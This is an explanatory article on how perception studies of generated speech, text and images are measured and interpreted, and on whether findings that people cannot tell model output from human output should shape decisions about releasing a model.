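# Human indistinguishability findings as triggers in generative model release decisions

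## What is a human indistinguishability finding, and how can it affect a model's release?

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large collection of examples, such as web pages, photographs or recorded speech, and produces new material of the same kind. ChatGPT writes text, for example, while other models produce images, video or speech. Developers must decide who may use their models and on what terms. Since 2019, several have explained these decisions partly by how human the output seems to people.

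The evidence comes from perception studies, in which researchers show or play material to people and ask them to judge whether it is real or generated, or how credible or natural it seems. One possible result is an indistinguishability finding, which means that people cannot reliably tell a model's output from its human-made or recorded counterpart. For example, if half the clips in a listening test are recordings and half are synthetic, someone who guesses will get about half right, and attentive listeners will do little better if the output is indistinguishable.

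A release trigger is a finding that a developer, or a rule, treats as a reason to release, delay, restrict or withdraw a model. Speech developers routinely publish listener ratings because high ratings are their goal, but they could also treat the same ratings as a warning. For example, the *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025), which accompanied a speech model that Microsoft gave away, opens with a chart showing the model beating its rivals on preference, realism and richness.

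Developers have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. In August 2019, OpenAI said it had become more cautious about releasing language models because readers found articles by its model GPT-2 almost as credible as real newspaper articles. Three months later, it said it was more inclined to release the largest version of GPT-2 because readers rated it only slightly more credible than the version already public. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) announced that a Microsoft speech model had reached "human parity" with recorded speech, warned of impersonation and said there were no plans for public access, but did not say that the parity result was the reason.

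None of these is strictly an indistinguishability finding. The GPT-2 readers judged credibility, and parity for VALL-E 2 meant that it scored above real recordings on measures of accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. Both results are closely related to indistinguishability findings, though, and developers have treated them in much the same way.

### What a developer can do with a model

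Developers can release a model in several ways between fully open and fully closed, though people often describe the choice as one or the other. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, is the usual reference on these options. Based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022, it arranges them into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but gives the developer less control over how people use it. If the developer keeps that control through a more closed release, it also keeps a good deal of power over a technology that affects other people.

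For decisions about realistic output, it helps to adjust the list slightly so that demonstrations and access for selected users are separate entries.

| Option | What outsiders get | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing, perhaps not even the news that the model exists | Yes, by releasing later |
| Paper and demos only | A description, plus samples that the developer chose | The model stays in house, but nobody can unpublish the method |
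| Gated access | Use of the model for approved customers or researchers, under conditions | Yes, as long as the model runs on the developer's servers |
| Hosted service | Use of the model through a website or programming interface | Yes, by blocking a user or switching off the service |
| Staged release | Access that widens in steps, by model size or group of users, with time between steps to look for harm | Later steps, yes; earlier ones only if the model stayed on the developer's servers |
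| Open weights | The model's trained parameters, for anyone to download and run | No |

Outsiders learn less from demos than they may think. Solaiman notes that developers can pick flattering or harmless samples, and that some image-model announcements showed only animals or human silhouettes. In October 2026 the payments company Block combined demos with gated access when it presented a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. The public page for Block's *Dessa* offers recorded conversations, and Block is giving a small group of AI safety researchers early access to the model.

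In Solaiman's scheme, gating is a separate choice that a developer can apply to either hosted or downloadable access. It works much better with hosted access, because a company can cut off an approved user who works on its servers, but not one who has downloaded the model and passes the file to a colleague. Hosted access also lets the developer log activity, limit how much anyone generates, and withdraw access quickly. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days in 2022 after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

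Staged release, which Solaiman places next to fully closed, is better understood as a timetable. It can end at any level of access, and GPT-2's ended with a public download. A leak can also end it early. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but somebody leaked them 12 days in.

Releasing open weights is the only release option a developer cannot reverse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a developer can stop further downloads but cannot revoke the copies people already hold, and by default cannot see how they use them. According to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, an international expert review of AI safety in February 2026 similarly concluded that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights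 are open. For example, Microsoft removed its text-to-speech code eleven days after publishing it, citing uses at odds with its stated intent, according to the project page for *VibeVoice* (2025), but a group of users, vibevoice-community (2025), kept a copy online.

How much an irreversible release matters depends partly on who can run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from people's access to it in practice. For example, Meta released the large language model Llama 3.1 405B with open weights, but running it locally takes at least eight specialised chips, which cost around $200,000, not including the servers. Speech models can run on far less hardware. Block says Dessa runs on a high-end MacBook Pro, so if a model of that size came out with open weights, hardware costs would deter few fraudsters.

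### From a finding to a decision

For decades a robotic voice told callers at once that nobody was there. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, a Newsweek column on Dessa, argues that lifelike models remove this protection and are "an incredible gift to scammers". That may well be right. But Croucher moves quickly from the realism of a voice to the harm it will do, and a developer who wants to hold a model back on these grounds needs several claims in between, plus one about whether holding it back would help. Written out, the inference has five steps:

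1. People fail the test: they cannot tell the output from the real thing.
2. They would also be deceived outside the test.
3. Deceiving them enables misuse.
4. This model adds to what is already possible with existing tools.
5. Holding the model back reduces the harm.

The conclusion holds only if all five steps are true, so doubts about each one add up. If each step has an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. (The 80% is illustrative, and most of these claims are matters of degree.) Even a one-in-three chance of preventing serious fraud could justify delaying release by a few months, especially if the alternative is to publish weights that nobody can recall. But a perception study can offer strong evidence only for the first step, and the other four still have to be argued for.

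Even the first step can fail, usually because the test measured something else. A listener can rate a clip as natural without judging that it came from a person. The choice of samples also affects the result. In the GPT-2 credibility research that OpenAI cited in August 2019, a person periodically selected which generated articles readers would see, so the result reflects that person's choices as well as the model's output. The selection also makes the test more realistic, since a propagandist would presumably select articles too. Block calls Dessa "the most authentic full-duplex speech model ever built" and supports this with recordings, but there is not yet a listening test.

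A test can understate or overstate how easily people are fooled in ordinary life. It may understate this because participants who know that some of the clips are fake listen for flaws, and a person answering the phone does not. It may overstate it because the person on the phone knows whether the caller usually asks for money and can hang up and ring back. Test material also tends to be short and clean. Chen and colleagues limit their parity claim to two collections of read speech and note that the quality of an imitation varies with background noise and with the length and quality of the voice sample.

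Even if people are also deceived in ordinary life, misuse still requires a person with a purpose, a means of reaching victims and a way past existing defences. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), an article on the same February 2026 expert review, mentions a study from the previous year in which 77% of participants mistook ChatGPT's text for human writing. The review nonetheless found limited evidence that malicious actors were using AI to manipulate people, or that internet users were sharing such content widely. Successful manipulators have good reason to stay hidden, so limited evidence does not show that manipulation is absent. Still, one plausible reading is that propaganda campaigns were limited by the difficulty of reaching an audience rather than of producing persuasive prose. Voice fraud looks different because it can succeed by convincing a single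 relative.

Generated content can also cause harm without deceiving anyone. A fabricated sexual image of a real person can humiliate them or be used to extort them even if every viewer knows it is fake. A release rule based only on indistinguishability would therefore allow the release of a model that can do serious damage without passing any test of realism.

Another consideration is marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the additional risk that a release creates compared with older technologies, closed models or some other reference point. To assess it, they ask researchers to name the threat and the likely actors, describe the existing risk and defences, show what the model adds, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. They applied this framework to seven studies of misuse, on topics including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and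 found the analysis incomplete in six.

Their two worked examples, which reflect the models of early 2024, reached different results, though realism alone would not have distinguished the two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders also benefit from them. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people, because open image models let people with no special skill produce pictures of a chosen person.

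How much a new voice model adds depends on the baseline. Almost any modern model adds a lot compared with a world without synthetic speech, but a new one may add almost nothing compared with the best model already available for download. OpenAI's second GPT-2 decision used the second kind of comparison, between one model size and the next. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but small increases can add up over a series of releases. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more convincing than the last public one, even if publicly available models become much more convincing overall.

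Withholding a model may also fail to reduce the harm, even where the harm is real. Other groups may build the same thing, as more than five had done with GPT-2 by August 2019, or someone may leak it. Withholding may hinder defenders more than attackers. According to MIT Technology Review, Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2, argued in 2019 that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would have used it well. Chen and colleagues list speech for people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, among the possible benefits of VALL-E 2. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh such benefits against marginal risk, or to account for what is lost by not releasing a model.

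Delaying a model's release is easier to defend than withholding it permanently, because the aim is more modest. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the GPT-2 release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) did not expect secrecy to last, because motivated actors could replicate the model. They hoped that releasing it in stages over nine months would give researchers a chance to reduce the risk of misuse and the public time to grow warier of what it reads. On this view, a developer who expects others to catch up still has grounds to wait, provided somebody uses the time to prepare.

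## How is indistinguishability measured, and what do the scores mean?

A model can pass one test of how human it seems and fail another, depending on what researchers ask and how. Most of the rating methods below come from research on text-to-speech systems, which read text aloud. The real-or-fake tests work the same way for writing, images and video.

| Test | What the participant gets | Question | Result |
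|---|---|---|---|
| Mean opinion score (MOS) | One clip at a time | How natural is it, from 1 to 5? | Average rating |
| Comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) | Two clips, often one real and one generated | Which is better, and by how much? | Average difference, usually between −3 and +3 |
| MUSHRA | Several versions of a sentence side by side, with a real recording for reference | How good is each, from 0 to 100? | Average rating for each system |
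| Single-item real-or-fake judgment | One item | Is it human or generated? | Human fooling rate, and the share of real items labelled human |
| Two-alternative forced choice | One real and one generated item | Which is real? | Percentage correct, where 50% is chance |
| Same-speaker judgment | Two clips | Could one person have produced both? | Average rating, or share of "yes" answers |
| Credibility rating | An article or other item | How believable is it? | Average rating |

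### Ratings of quality

The mean opinion score is the usual measure in speech research, and it works well when systems differ obviously in quality. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate text-to-speech, points out that ratings now bunch together near the top of the scale, which makes good systems hard to separate. A system's score also depends on what else is in the test, because listeners tend to use the whole scale however good or bad the clips are. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) set out to measure this tendency in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. A decent system can therefore score higher when tested alongside poor systems than alongside excellent ones, so a 4.5 may not mean the same thing in two different papers.

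Listeners notice smaller differences when they compare samples directly. *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested an older system called VITS both ways. On the 1-to-5 scale, VITS scored 4.49 and human recordings 4.52, a gap that could easily be chance. On the comparative scale, VITS scored 0.19 below the recordings, which would be very unlikely if listeners had no real preference (p = 0.0003).

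A comparative score near zero does not show that listeners cannot tell two clips apart. If half of them prefer the recording by two points and half prefer the synthetic version by two points, the average is zero even though everyone heard a difference. A score clearly above zero, which developers tend to present as beating human speech, is evidence that the clips sound different, because listeners who could hear no difference would have no consistent preference. For example, *StyleTTS 2* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2023) reported that listeners preferred the synthetic speech to real recordings by 0.28 points, on a scale that the researchers had widened to run from −6 to +6.

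MUSHRA (multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor) lets listeners compare many systems at once. The rules are in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), a standard from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Each listener gets a labelled reference recording, an unlabelled copy of it, the systems under test, and some deliberately degraded versions called anchors. Researchers exclude anyone who scores the unlabelled copy below 90 on more than 15% of items. The test is meant for audio of intermediate quality. Under the standard, results may be invalid if most scores fall between 80 and 100, the range that developers of lifelike speech aim for.

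The labelled reference can also bias the scores. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) reports 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners, who judged three systems in Hindi and Tamil. In Tamil, listeners scored StyleTTS 2 about 14 points below the human recordings. But when 15 listeners compared the two without knowing which was which, they slightly preferred StyleTTS 2 (+0.24). The researchers' explanation is that listeners mark down any speech that differs from the labelled recording, even if a person could have said the sentence that way. In Hindi, the anchor, which is supposed to mark the low end of the scale, scored higher than all three systems.

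### Questions about what is real, who is speaking and what to believe

Single-item judgment is the most direct test of whether people mistake generated material for human. It produces a human fooling rate, the share of generated items that people label as human. This rate means little without the share of real items that people label as human, because people also doubt real recordings.

In a two-alternative forced choice, the participant knows that exactly one of the two items is real and decides which seems more real. Perception researchers like this design because a participant's general suspicion makes no difference. But it is less like ordinary life, where someone who gets a call from a supposed relative has no genuine recording of the same words to compare it with.

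Same-speaker judgments measure how well a system imitates a particular person. Li and colleagues asked listeners to rate from 1 to 5 whether two clips could have come from the same speaker, and told them to "listen beyond the distortion" if a clip sounded degraded. Real clips of the same person scored 4.35, and imitations based on three seconds of speech scored 4.03. Under those instructions, an obviously synthetic clip can still score high. An impersonator needs a voice that resembles the victim and also passes as live speech, and a similarity score, such as the one behind part of VALL-E 2's parity claim, measures only the resemblance.

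Credibility ratings, such as those OpenAI relied on for GPT-2, might be equal for generated and real articles even when readers can tell the two apart. A reader can believe an article while suspecting that software wrote it, or dismiss a genuine newspaper story as implausible.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Two people who are equally good at telling real clips from generated ones can have very different fooling rates if one of them is more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates this ability from suspicion. It assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of how human it sounds. Real clips sound more human on average, but impressions vary from clip to clip, so those of real and generated clips overlap. The simplest version of the theory treats the impressions from each group as a bell curve and gives both curves the same spread. The distance between their centres, in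 standard deviations, is the listener's sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). The listener labels a clip human if it sounds more human than some cut-off. A more suspicious listener has a higher cut-off, which lowers the fooling rate without changing d′.

To calculate d′, count a hit when a listener labels a real clip human, and a false alarm when the listener labels a generated clip human. The false alarm rate is then the same thing as the human fooling rate, and

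d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Two listeners can be equally good at telling real clips from generated ones, both with a d′ of 0.5, and still have very different fooling rates. If a trusting listener accepts 90% of real clips as human, the formula implies that this person also accepts 78% of generated ones. A wary listener who accepts only 40% of real clips would accept 23% of generated ones, a fooling rate 55 points lower.

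Sensitivity also makes it possible to compare different kinds of test. An unbiased listener who hears one clip at a time puts the cut-off halfway between the two centres, at a distance of d′/2 from each. If Φ is the reverse of z, turning standard deviations back into a proportion, this listener is right with probability

single-item accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

In a forced choice, the listener compares two impressions and picks the stronger one. The difference between the impressions is d′ on average. Because both of them vary, the spread of that difference is √2 times the spread of one, so

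forced-choice accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

A d′ of 0.5 therefore gives about 60% correct on single clips and about 64% on pairs. A d′ of 1 gives about 69% and 76%. Someone who read a 60% single-clip result in one paper and a 64% paired result in another might conclude that the second model was easier to spot, even though listeners had found both equally hard. Perception researchers routinely treat the two tasks as measures of one underlying ability. For instance, *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) presents procedures that estimate that ability from either task.

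The assumption of equal spread is often wrong. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* cautions that in detection experiments, impressions tend to vary more when the target is present than when it is absent. Something similar may well apply to speech, since Li and colleagues suggest that people's delivery varies more than their system's does. It is safest to treat d′ as an approximation and to publish the hit and false alarm rates with it. Balanced accuracy, which averages the percentages of real and generated items that people label correctly, is also useful. It does not assume that impressions follow bell curves, although an extreme cut-off can still pull it towards 50%.

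### How often listeners took synthetic speech for human

*The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, August 2025) used fooling rates to check claims of human-level speech. The researchers recruited 135 native speakers of American English through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and collected over 30,300 ratings. Participants wore headphones, heard each clip to the end and then labelled it human or machine. In each experiment, at least 30 people rated each system on 30 sentences. The researchers call this a binary forced-choice test, but listeners heard one clip at a time, so it is a single-item test and only the first accuracy formula applies.

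They began with five open models and three widely used collections of recorded speech. StyleTTS 2 did best, and listeners labelled its clips human 50.9% of the time, compared with 74.1% for real recordings. In a different experiment, listeners had preferred StyleTTS 2 to the real recordings in LJSpeech, a collection of audiobook clips, giving it a preference score of +0.28. In this one, listeners were clearly more likely to take the LJSpeech recordings for human, labelling them human 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the system's clips.

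A fooling rate near 50% suggests guessing only if listeners label real clips human about as often as generated ones. Here, they labelled 74.1% of the real clips human, compared with 50.9% of StyleTTS 2's. Since they correctly identified the other 49.1% of StyleTTS 2's clips, their balanced accuracy was about 62%. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) was z(0.741) − z(0.509), or about 0.62. If the theory's assumptions hold, the same people would pick out the real clip about 67% of the time in a forced choice between a real and a generated clip. They could hear a difference, but far from reliably, and many people would be fooled.

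The researchers then used two voices from Expresso, a collection of conversational speech by professional actors, and added the commercial services ElevenLabs and PlayHT. The balanced accuracy column below follows from the published fooling rates.

| Speech | Labelled human | Balanced accuracy against real speech | MUSHRA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | 71.5% | 49.6% | 85.4 |
| Real recordings | 70.7% | – | 74.8 |
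| ElevenLabs | 69.9% | 50.4% | 80.4 |
| F5-TTS | 50.3% | 60.2% | 70.8 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 44.6% | 63.0% | 68.2 |
| XTTS | 41.8% | 64.4% | 76.6 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 71.2 |
| VoiceCraft | 30.5% | 70.1% | 49.0 |

Listeners labelled ElevenLabs' speech human 69.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as they labelled real speech human, so they were at chance in telling the two apart. Chance is not always 50%, and a reader who assumed it was would wrongly conclude that StyleTTS 2's 50.9% meant its speech was indistinguishable from real speech and that ElevenLabs' 69.9% was even better.

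With some systems, people apparently like the sound of a clip but still notice that a machine made it. XTTS scored slightly higher than real speech on MUSHRA but fooled listeners only 41.8% of the time. To find out why, Varadhan and colleagues asked 15 people to tick the flaws that made a clip sound machine-made. They ticked "digital" voice quality for 36% of clips from open systems, 9% from commercial ones and 7% of real recordings. Unnatural pauses and flat delivery were the next most common complaints about the open systems.

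The researchers also trained two of the open models further on about 40 hours of Expresso speech. The fooling rate for F5-TTS barely rose, from 50.3% to 52.2%, but VoiceCraft's rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. So a fooling rate measured at release may understate the rate users can reach by training an open model further.

This is good evidence that quality scores and fooling rates can diverge, but weaker evidence about how convincing synthetic speech is in general. The Expresso results cover only two voices. The researchers also told listeners what to listen for, including robotic sound, odd pauses and mispronunciations, which presumably made them harder to fool. The open models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, before newer ones such as VibeVoice, so the gap they found between open and commercial systems may no longer exist.

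### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose people get 52% of answers right on a test where chance is 50%. With 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 59%. This includes chance, so a researcher would report no significant difference, but it also includes 58%, which would be noticeably better than guessing. With 10,000 answers, the interval is 51% to 53%, and the researcher would report that people can tell the difference (p < 0.001), even though an ability that slight would hardly protect anyone.

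An indistinguishability finding depends on whether performance is close enough to chance, and checking this calls for an equivalence test. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the standard procedure. The researcher first chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, then tests whether the true value could lie above the margin and whether it could lie below. If the data rule out both, the researcher can claim equivalence. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely inside the margin.

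With a margin of five points either side of chance, people would have to score between 45% and 55%. The 90% interval for 200 answers is about 46% to 58%, which extends above that range, so the small study does not establish whether people can tell the difference. The 90% interval for 10,000 answers is about 51% to 53%, which is within the range, so the large study shows a difference that is real but negligible by this standard. At 52% correct, a study would need about 750 answers to pass, and even at exactly 50% it would need about 270. These are minimums because the calculation treats every answer as independent, whereas in most studies each person gives many answers.

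The five-point margin is only an example. Tomek and colleagues say that there is no universal rule for choosing a margin, and that the choice should depend partly on the consequences of acting on the result. They want researchers to justify their choice openly. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the margin in advance so that no one can choose it to suit the data. Researchers also have to specify which test the margin applies to. A score of 55% on single clips corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25, and listeners with that sensitivity would score about 57% in a forced choice, so the same listeners could produce a pass on one test and a fail on the other.

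Speech researchers have often used a weaker standard. In 2022 Tan and colleagues formally defined a system as achieving human-level quality on a set of test sentences if its quality scores show no statistically significant difference from those of the corresponding human recordings. Taken literally, this definition makes it easier to pass with a weak experiment, because a significant difference is harder to find with fewer listeners. The accompanying guidelines address part of the problem by calling for at least 50 sentences, more than 20 native speakers comparing each pair, and an average comparative score close to zero as well as p above 0.05. NaturalSpeech passed on LJSpeech with a score of −0.01 (p = 0.69), and the same design had been sensitive enough to detect VITS's deficit of 0.19. But the guidelines set no numerical margin for "close to zero". The scores also measure quality, so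 passing does not establish that people would take the speech for human.

A later result suggests that NaturalSpeech fell short of human speech. In tests by Li and colleagues in 2023, listeners preferred StyleTTS 2 to NaturalSpeech by 1.07 points and to real recordings by only 0.28 on the same scale. Subtracting one score from the other would put NaturalSpeech about 0.8 points below the recordings. That subtraction may not be valid, and the comparison with NaturalSpeech used only 20 of its clips, which its developers had supplied. Still, a gap of that size is hard to reconcile with a tie between NaturalSpeech and the recordings.

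The ElevenLabs result is better supported. Varadhan and colleagues give margins of error of just over four points for the Expresso fooling rates. If the ratings are treated as independent, the 90% interval for balanced accuracy is roughly 48% to 53%, which is within five points of chance (50%). This is reasonable evidence that those listeners performed close to chance on those two voices, and more than a failure to find a difference.

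### How the set-up changes the result

A model's score depends partly on which human recordings it is compared with. In the NaturalSpeech test, judges left out recordings with strange rhythms. When Tan and colleagues included those recordings, the score rose from −0.01 to +0.09, which put the system ahead of the human speakers. Its successor, *NaturalSpeech 2* (2023), roughly tied with recordings from the LibriSpeech collection and beat those from VCTK by 0.30, a gap that its developers call large. The developers had also generated several versions of each clip and filtered them with a scoring model, so listeners heard better samples than a user would get on a first attempt.

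Human speech can sound worse when a recording is cut into clips. Li and colleagues suspect this is partly why listeners preferred StyleTTS 2 to the human recordings on LJSpeech, where a sentence from the middle of an audiobook may sound odd out of context. On VCTK, whose speakers read unrelated sentences, the advantage disappeared (−0.02).

Varadhan and colleagues argue that researchers should use recordings that listeners readily accept as human, because a system can match monotonous speech without being very lifelike. This seems right, but their figures show that such recordings are hard to find. Listeners labelled the expressive Expresso recordings human 70.7% of the time, the same rate as for LibriSpeech and lower than the 78.3% for LJSpeech. Perhaps lively acting is harder for a machine to imitate but no more convincing as human speech.

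The choice of listeners can matter even more. *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2023) repeated the same kind of 1-to-5 rating test with different people, using the same 200 clips from three systems and a human speaker. The systems are old now, but because the clips never changed, the differences in scores must come from the listeners and the way the researchers ran each test. The table gives the results for VITS. Mechanical Turk is Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and all of its workers in the table had good approval records.

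| Listeners | VITS | Real speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, any country | 3.74 | 3.74 | 0.00 |
| Mechanical Turk, any country, passed a listening test | 3.96 | 4.16 | 0.20 |
| Mechanical Turk, India | 4.10 | 4.15 | 0.05 |
| Mechanical Turk, United States | 3.79 | 3.87 | 0.08 |
| Mechanical Turk, United Kingdom | 3.17 | 3.71 | 0.54 |
| University students in Taiwan | 3.46 | 3.76 | 0.30 |
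| Prolific, United States | 3.12 | 4.12 | 1.00 |

A developer could have cited the first row as evidence that VITS had reached human parity, or the last row as evidence that it was far short of it. The Prolific row comes from just nine people, who each rated all 200 clips, so it may partly reflect who they were. Some of the Mechanical Turk workers may not have listened carefully. In the second row's test, 90 workers each heard ten pairs of clips and had to pick the more natural clip in each pair. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human recordings, but 29 scored above 70%. Guessing would have led only about five people to score that high, so some listeners were evidently much better than others, and an average near chance can hide a minority who can tell the difference.

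In a study by Chiang and colleagues, changing the instructions to listeners changed the ranking of three speech synthesis systems but never produced parity with real speech. Prolific listeners rated VITS the best of the three when given only a 1-to-5 scale, and the worst when told to consider fluency, intonation, distortion and noise. Real speech stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 points ahead of VITS under all four sets of instructions. Readers usually cannot check details like these. Of 80 speech synthesis papers from a 2022 conference that Chiang and colleagues surveyed, none described its listening test fully enough for someone else to repeat it, and 68 did not explain how listeners were screened.

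Clip length matters because some flaws take time to emerge. The ITU standard recommends clips of about ten seconds, partly to avoid tiring listeners and partly because ratings of long clips depend too much on how they begin and end. These are good reasons when comparing sound quality, but a phone call lasts much longer, and a voice that repeats the same melody in every sentence may sound fine in a single sentence. Varadhan and colleagues, in their work on MUSHRA, cite an earlier finding that people rate sentences differently when they hear them alone than when they hear them in whole paragraphs.

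A system can fail in more ways when it has to hold a conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a test of systems that listen and reply in speech, in which people judged whole dialogues. The judges labelled real conversations human up to 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, and none of the systems passed. Synthetic voices performing scripts that closely resembled real conversation did better than most of the systems but worse than people, which suggests that judges recognised the systems by their replies as well as their sound. The researchers also expect that such tests may become harder to pass as the public gets used to AI. If so, a model's fooling rate could fall over time even if the model didn't change, and comparing this year's model with last year's would require testing both on the same listeners.

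## How well can people tell generated voices, text, images and video from real ones?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, people's accuracy ranged from worse than guessing to almost perfect. It depended partly on the medium, but also on who was judging, how much they heard or read, and whether someone had picked out the most convincing samples beforehand.

### Voices

A voice clone can deceive people about who is speaking, about whether a person is speaking at all, or both. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested these two kinds of deception separately. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans from recordings, using ElevenLabs' instant cloning service. The same company's technology had produced the fake voice of President Biden used in January 2024 phone calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary.

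The researchers played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They didn't tell participants that some voices were synthetic, which makes the test more like an ordinary phone call. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median participant answered "same" 83% of the time. Another 300 people heard single clips, mostly a few seconds long, and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly judged 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones, which is somewhat better than guessing (a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.7).

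A much larger and more recent study seems to contradict the identity result. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, using clones from another company, Cartesia. When listeners heard a clone and a genuine recording of the person it imitated, they judged the two clips to be the same person only 59% of the time. Comparing the results for real voices with those for clones makes the two studies easier to reconcile.

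| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median participant) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices or backgrounds | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners also judged two genuine recordings of one speaker to be different people 31% of the time, so cloning added only ten points to the error rate. They probably made these errors because the recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, where a speaker's mood, microphone and room all change. When both clips came from a single recording, listeners answered "same" 91% of the time. Barrington and colleagues' speakers all used one web application and mostly read out short sentences, which made their real voices easy to match. The studies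 also used different cloning systems, and a median can be well above an average when many people score near the top. In both studies, listeners matched a clone to its speaker less often than they matched a real recording, but far more often than they matched a different person.

The 41% therefore doesn't measure how many people would see through an impersonation. Someone who thinks a clone is a different person might think the same of a genuine call from a relative with a cold. Listeners could also name the public figure speaking in only about 22% of trials, whereas the target of a family-emergency scam knows the voice well. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people are less likely to mistake one speaker for two when they know the speaker. This could help an impersonator, but knowing someone's voice could also make a wrong detail stand out, and it isn't obvious which effect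 is larger.

Results for one system or group of speakers may not hold for another. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, asked 67 native speakers of Mandarin to compare the voices of 40 people with their clones. Listeners rated clones of speakers with standard accents as closer to the original than clones of speakers with heavy accents. Clones from MiniMax and AnyVoice generally scored higher than those from ElevenLabs.

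The strongest evidence that voice clones can pass as human comes from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The study tested for "hyperrealism", in which people take generated material for human more often than the real thing, as some researchers have found with faces. The researchers used ElevenLabs to clone 40 recorded speakers and to invent 40 other voices. Fifty British listeners heard the real, cloned and invented voices mixed together, and labelled 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices as human. The study found no hyperrealism overall, although a few clones sounded more real than the voices they copied.

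The average listener's sensitivity to the difference between cloned and real voices was 0.13. The upper end of the 90% confidence interval was about 0.22, below the 0.25 that corresponds to the five-point margin in the earlier example. By that standard, the clones were indistinguishable, at least for these 40 voices.

That is unusual, since a large share of studies put accuracy on voice clones between 60% and 80%, according to the review of earlier work in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Lavan and colleagues made the task harder by using single sentences read aloud, regenerating clones with obvious glitches, and removing breaths and other noises from every clip, real or synthetic. Those sounds may be what helps listeners recognise real people. In Barrington and colleagues' study, only six clips got a correct answer from every listener.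 All six were real, five were unscripted, and the researchers noticed mouth clicks and "ums" in them. A fraudster can tidy up a fake, but real callers still breathe and stumble, so Lavan and colleagues' test probably overstates how hard it is to recognise a genuine voice.

Listeners seem better at telling cloned voices from real ones when clips are longer and less scripted. In a small follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found median accuracy of 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of scripting. Their suggestion to ask a suspicious caller open-ended questions is sensible, but they tested clones reading transcripts of what real people had said. A system that has to invent its answers may be easier or harder to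 catch. Every system failed the spoken-dialogue test described earlier, which is some reason to think it is easier.

Hesitations can mislead listeners, however. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote four scam-call scripts that included "uhs" and pauses, and had both people and synthetic voices perform them. Their 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. A score that far below chance suggests listeners heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The study used only two human readers and two synthetic voices, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general.

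### Are listeners getting worse?

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 listening game with newer systems. Anyone could play online, and 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on real clips and on output from 138 systems. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings, rather than worse at hearing the signs of synthesis.

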